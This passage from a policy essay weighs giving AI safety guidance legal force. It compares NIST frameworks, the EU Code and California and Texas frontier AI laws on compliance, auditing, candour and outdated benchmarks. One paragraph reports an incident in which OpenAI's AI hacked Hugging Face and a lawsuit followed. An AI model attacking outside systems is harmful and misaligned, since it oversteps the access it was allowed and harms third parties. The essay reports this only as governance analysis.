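The main argument for giving guidance legal force is that more companies will comply. Evidence from cybersecurity partly supports this. The compulsory clause for defence contractors spread much further than NIST's framework did in voluntary sectors. But in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently carry out the required measures, and in November 2025 the department began phasing in a certification scheme because it could no longer rely on their word. The frontier AI laws have produced less visible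 change so far. The number of companies with safety frameworks was no higher in September 2026 than just before California's law took effect. Most of the American companies covered by the law had already published a framework, so the law mainly added a penalty for failing to follow it.

Auditors benefit more clearly. They can hold a company to a text it is legally required to follow, even if the company later finds it inconvenient, and they can see how companies differ. This depends on how precise the text is, so a vague framework under SB 53 would be of little use to them.

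Comparing the EU's Code with NIST's misuse guideline suggests that institutes can become cautious even when their guidance has no legal force. NIST softened its guideline and then left it unfinished, although nobody had to follow it. The EU's experts finished a Code with legal consequences about ten weeks after their deadline of 2 May 2025, and kept the thresholds. Institutes may still write more cautiously if every sentence could end up in court, since lawyers and trade associations fight harder over a binding text. Two documents can't settle the matter, and the EU had a statutory deadline that NIST lacked.

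A more serious risk is that companies become less candid. The misuse guideline asks them to write down forecasts, doubts and reasons for release, which are records that a plaintiff would want. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked the company Hugging Face. Duball relays press reports that the complaint relies on a computer fraud law and apparently also cites California's frontier AI act. The reports also say that company emails show staff had raised security concerns months before the hack. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that staff should put fewer worries in writing. Developers might also give government testers less access if the flaws they find could soon become evidence in a lawsuit. The detailed cooperation behind the 2025 repairs took place under agreements that carried no penalties.

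Despite the legal exposure, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026, while California's law was in force. They may have expected the news to come out anyway, and their disclosures don't show what they withheld. Zhu compared framework revisions from before and after the law, but there were too few to show whether the law had made companies less open. As a partial remedy, California exempts incident reports from public records requests. A legislature could go further and bar plaintiffs from using a prompt, honest report as evidence, while still letting them prove the harm in other ways.

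Law can also freeze methods that researchers are still improving, as the defence clause has already done. It originally required the version of SP 800-171 in force when the government invited bids, but in May 2024, days before NIST published its third revision, the Pentagon told contractors to stay with the second, from 2020. This gave contractors a stable target but kept them on an older text. An older text matters less for password and access rules, which are still mostly sound after four years, than for an AI benchmark, which would be useless by then because current models would get nearly everything right.

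The newer AI laws mostly avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish and follow a framework without naming particular tests. The EU expects to review its Code at least every two years, but nearly five model generations could pass in that time at the recent pace. The Texas law avoids the delay by referring to NIST's latest version, but the legal defence it offers then changes whenever the White House changes its instructions to NIST. Legislators can reduce both risks by putting the lasting duties into law, such as testing before release, setting a limit in advance and admitting an independent auditor. They can leave the choice of tests to documents that an institute can revise within months.
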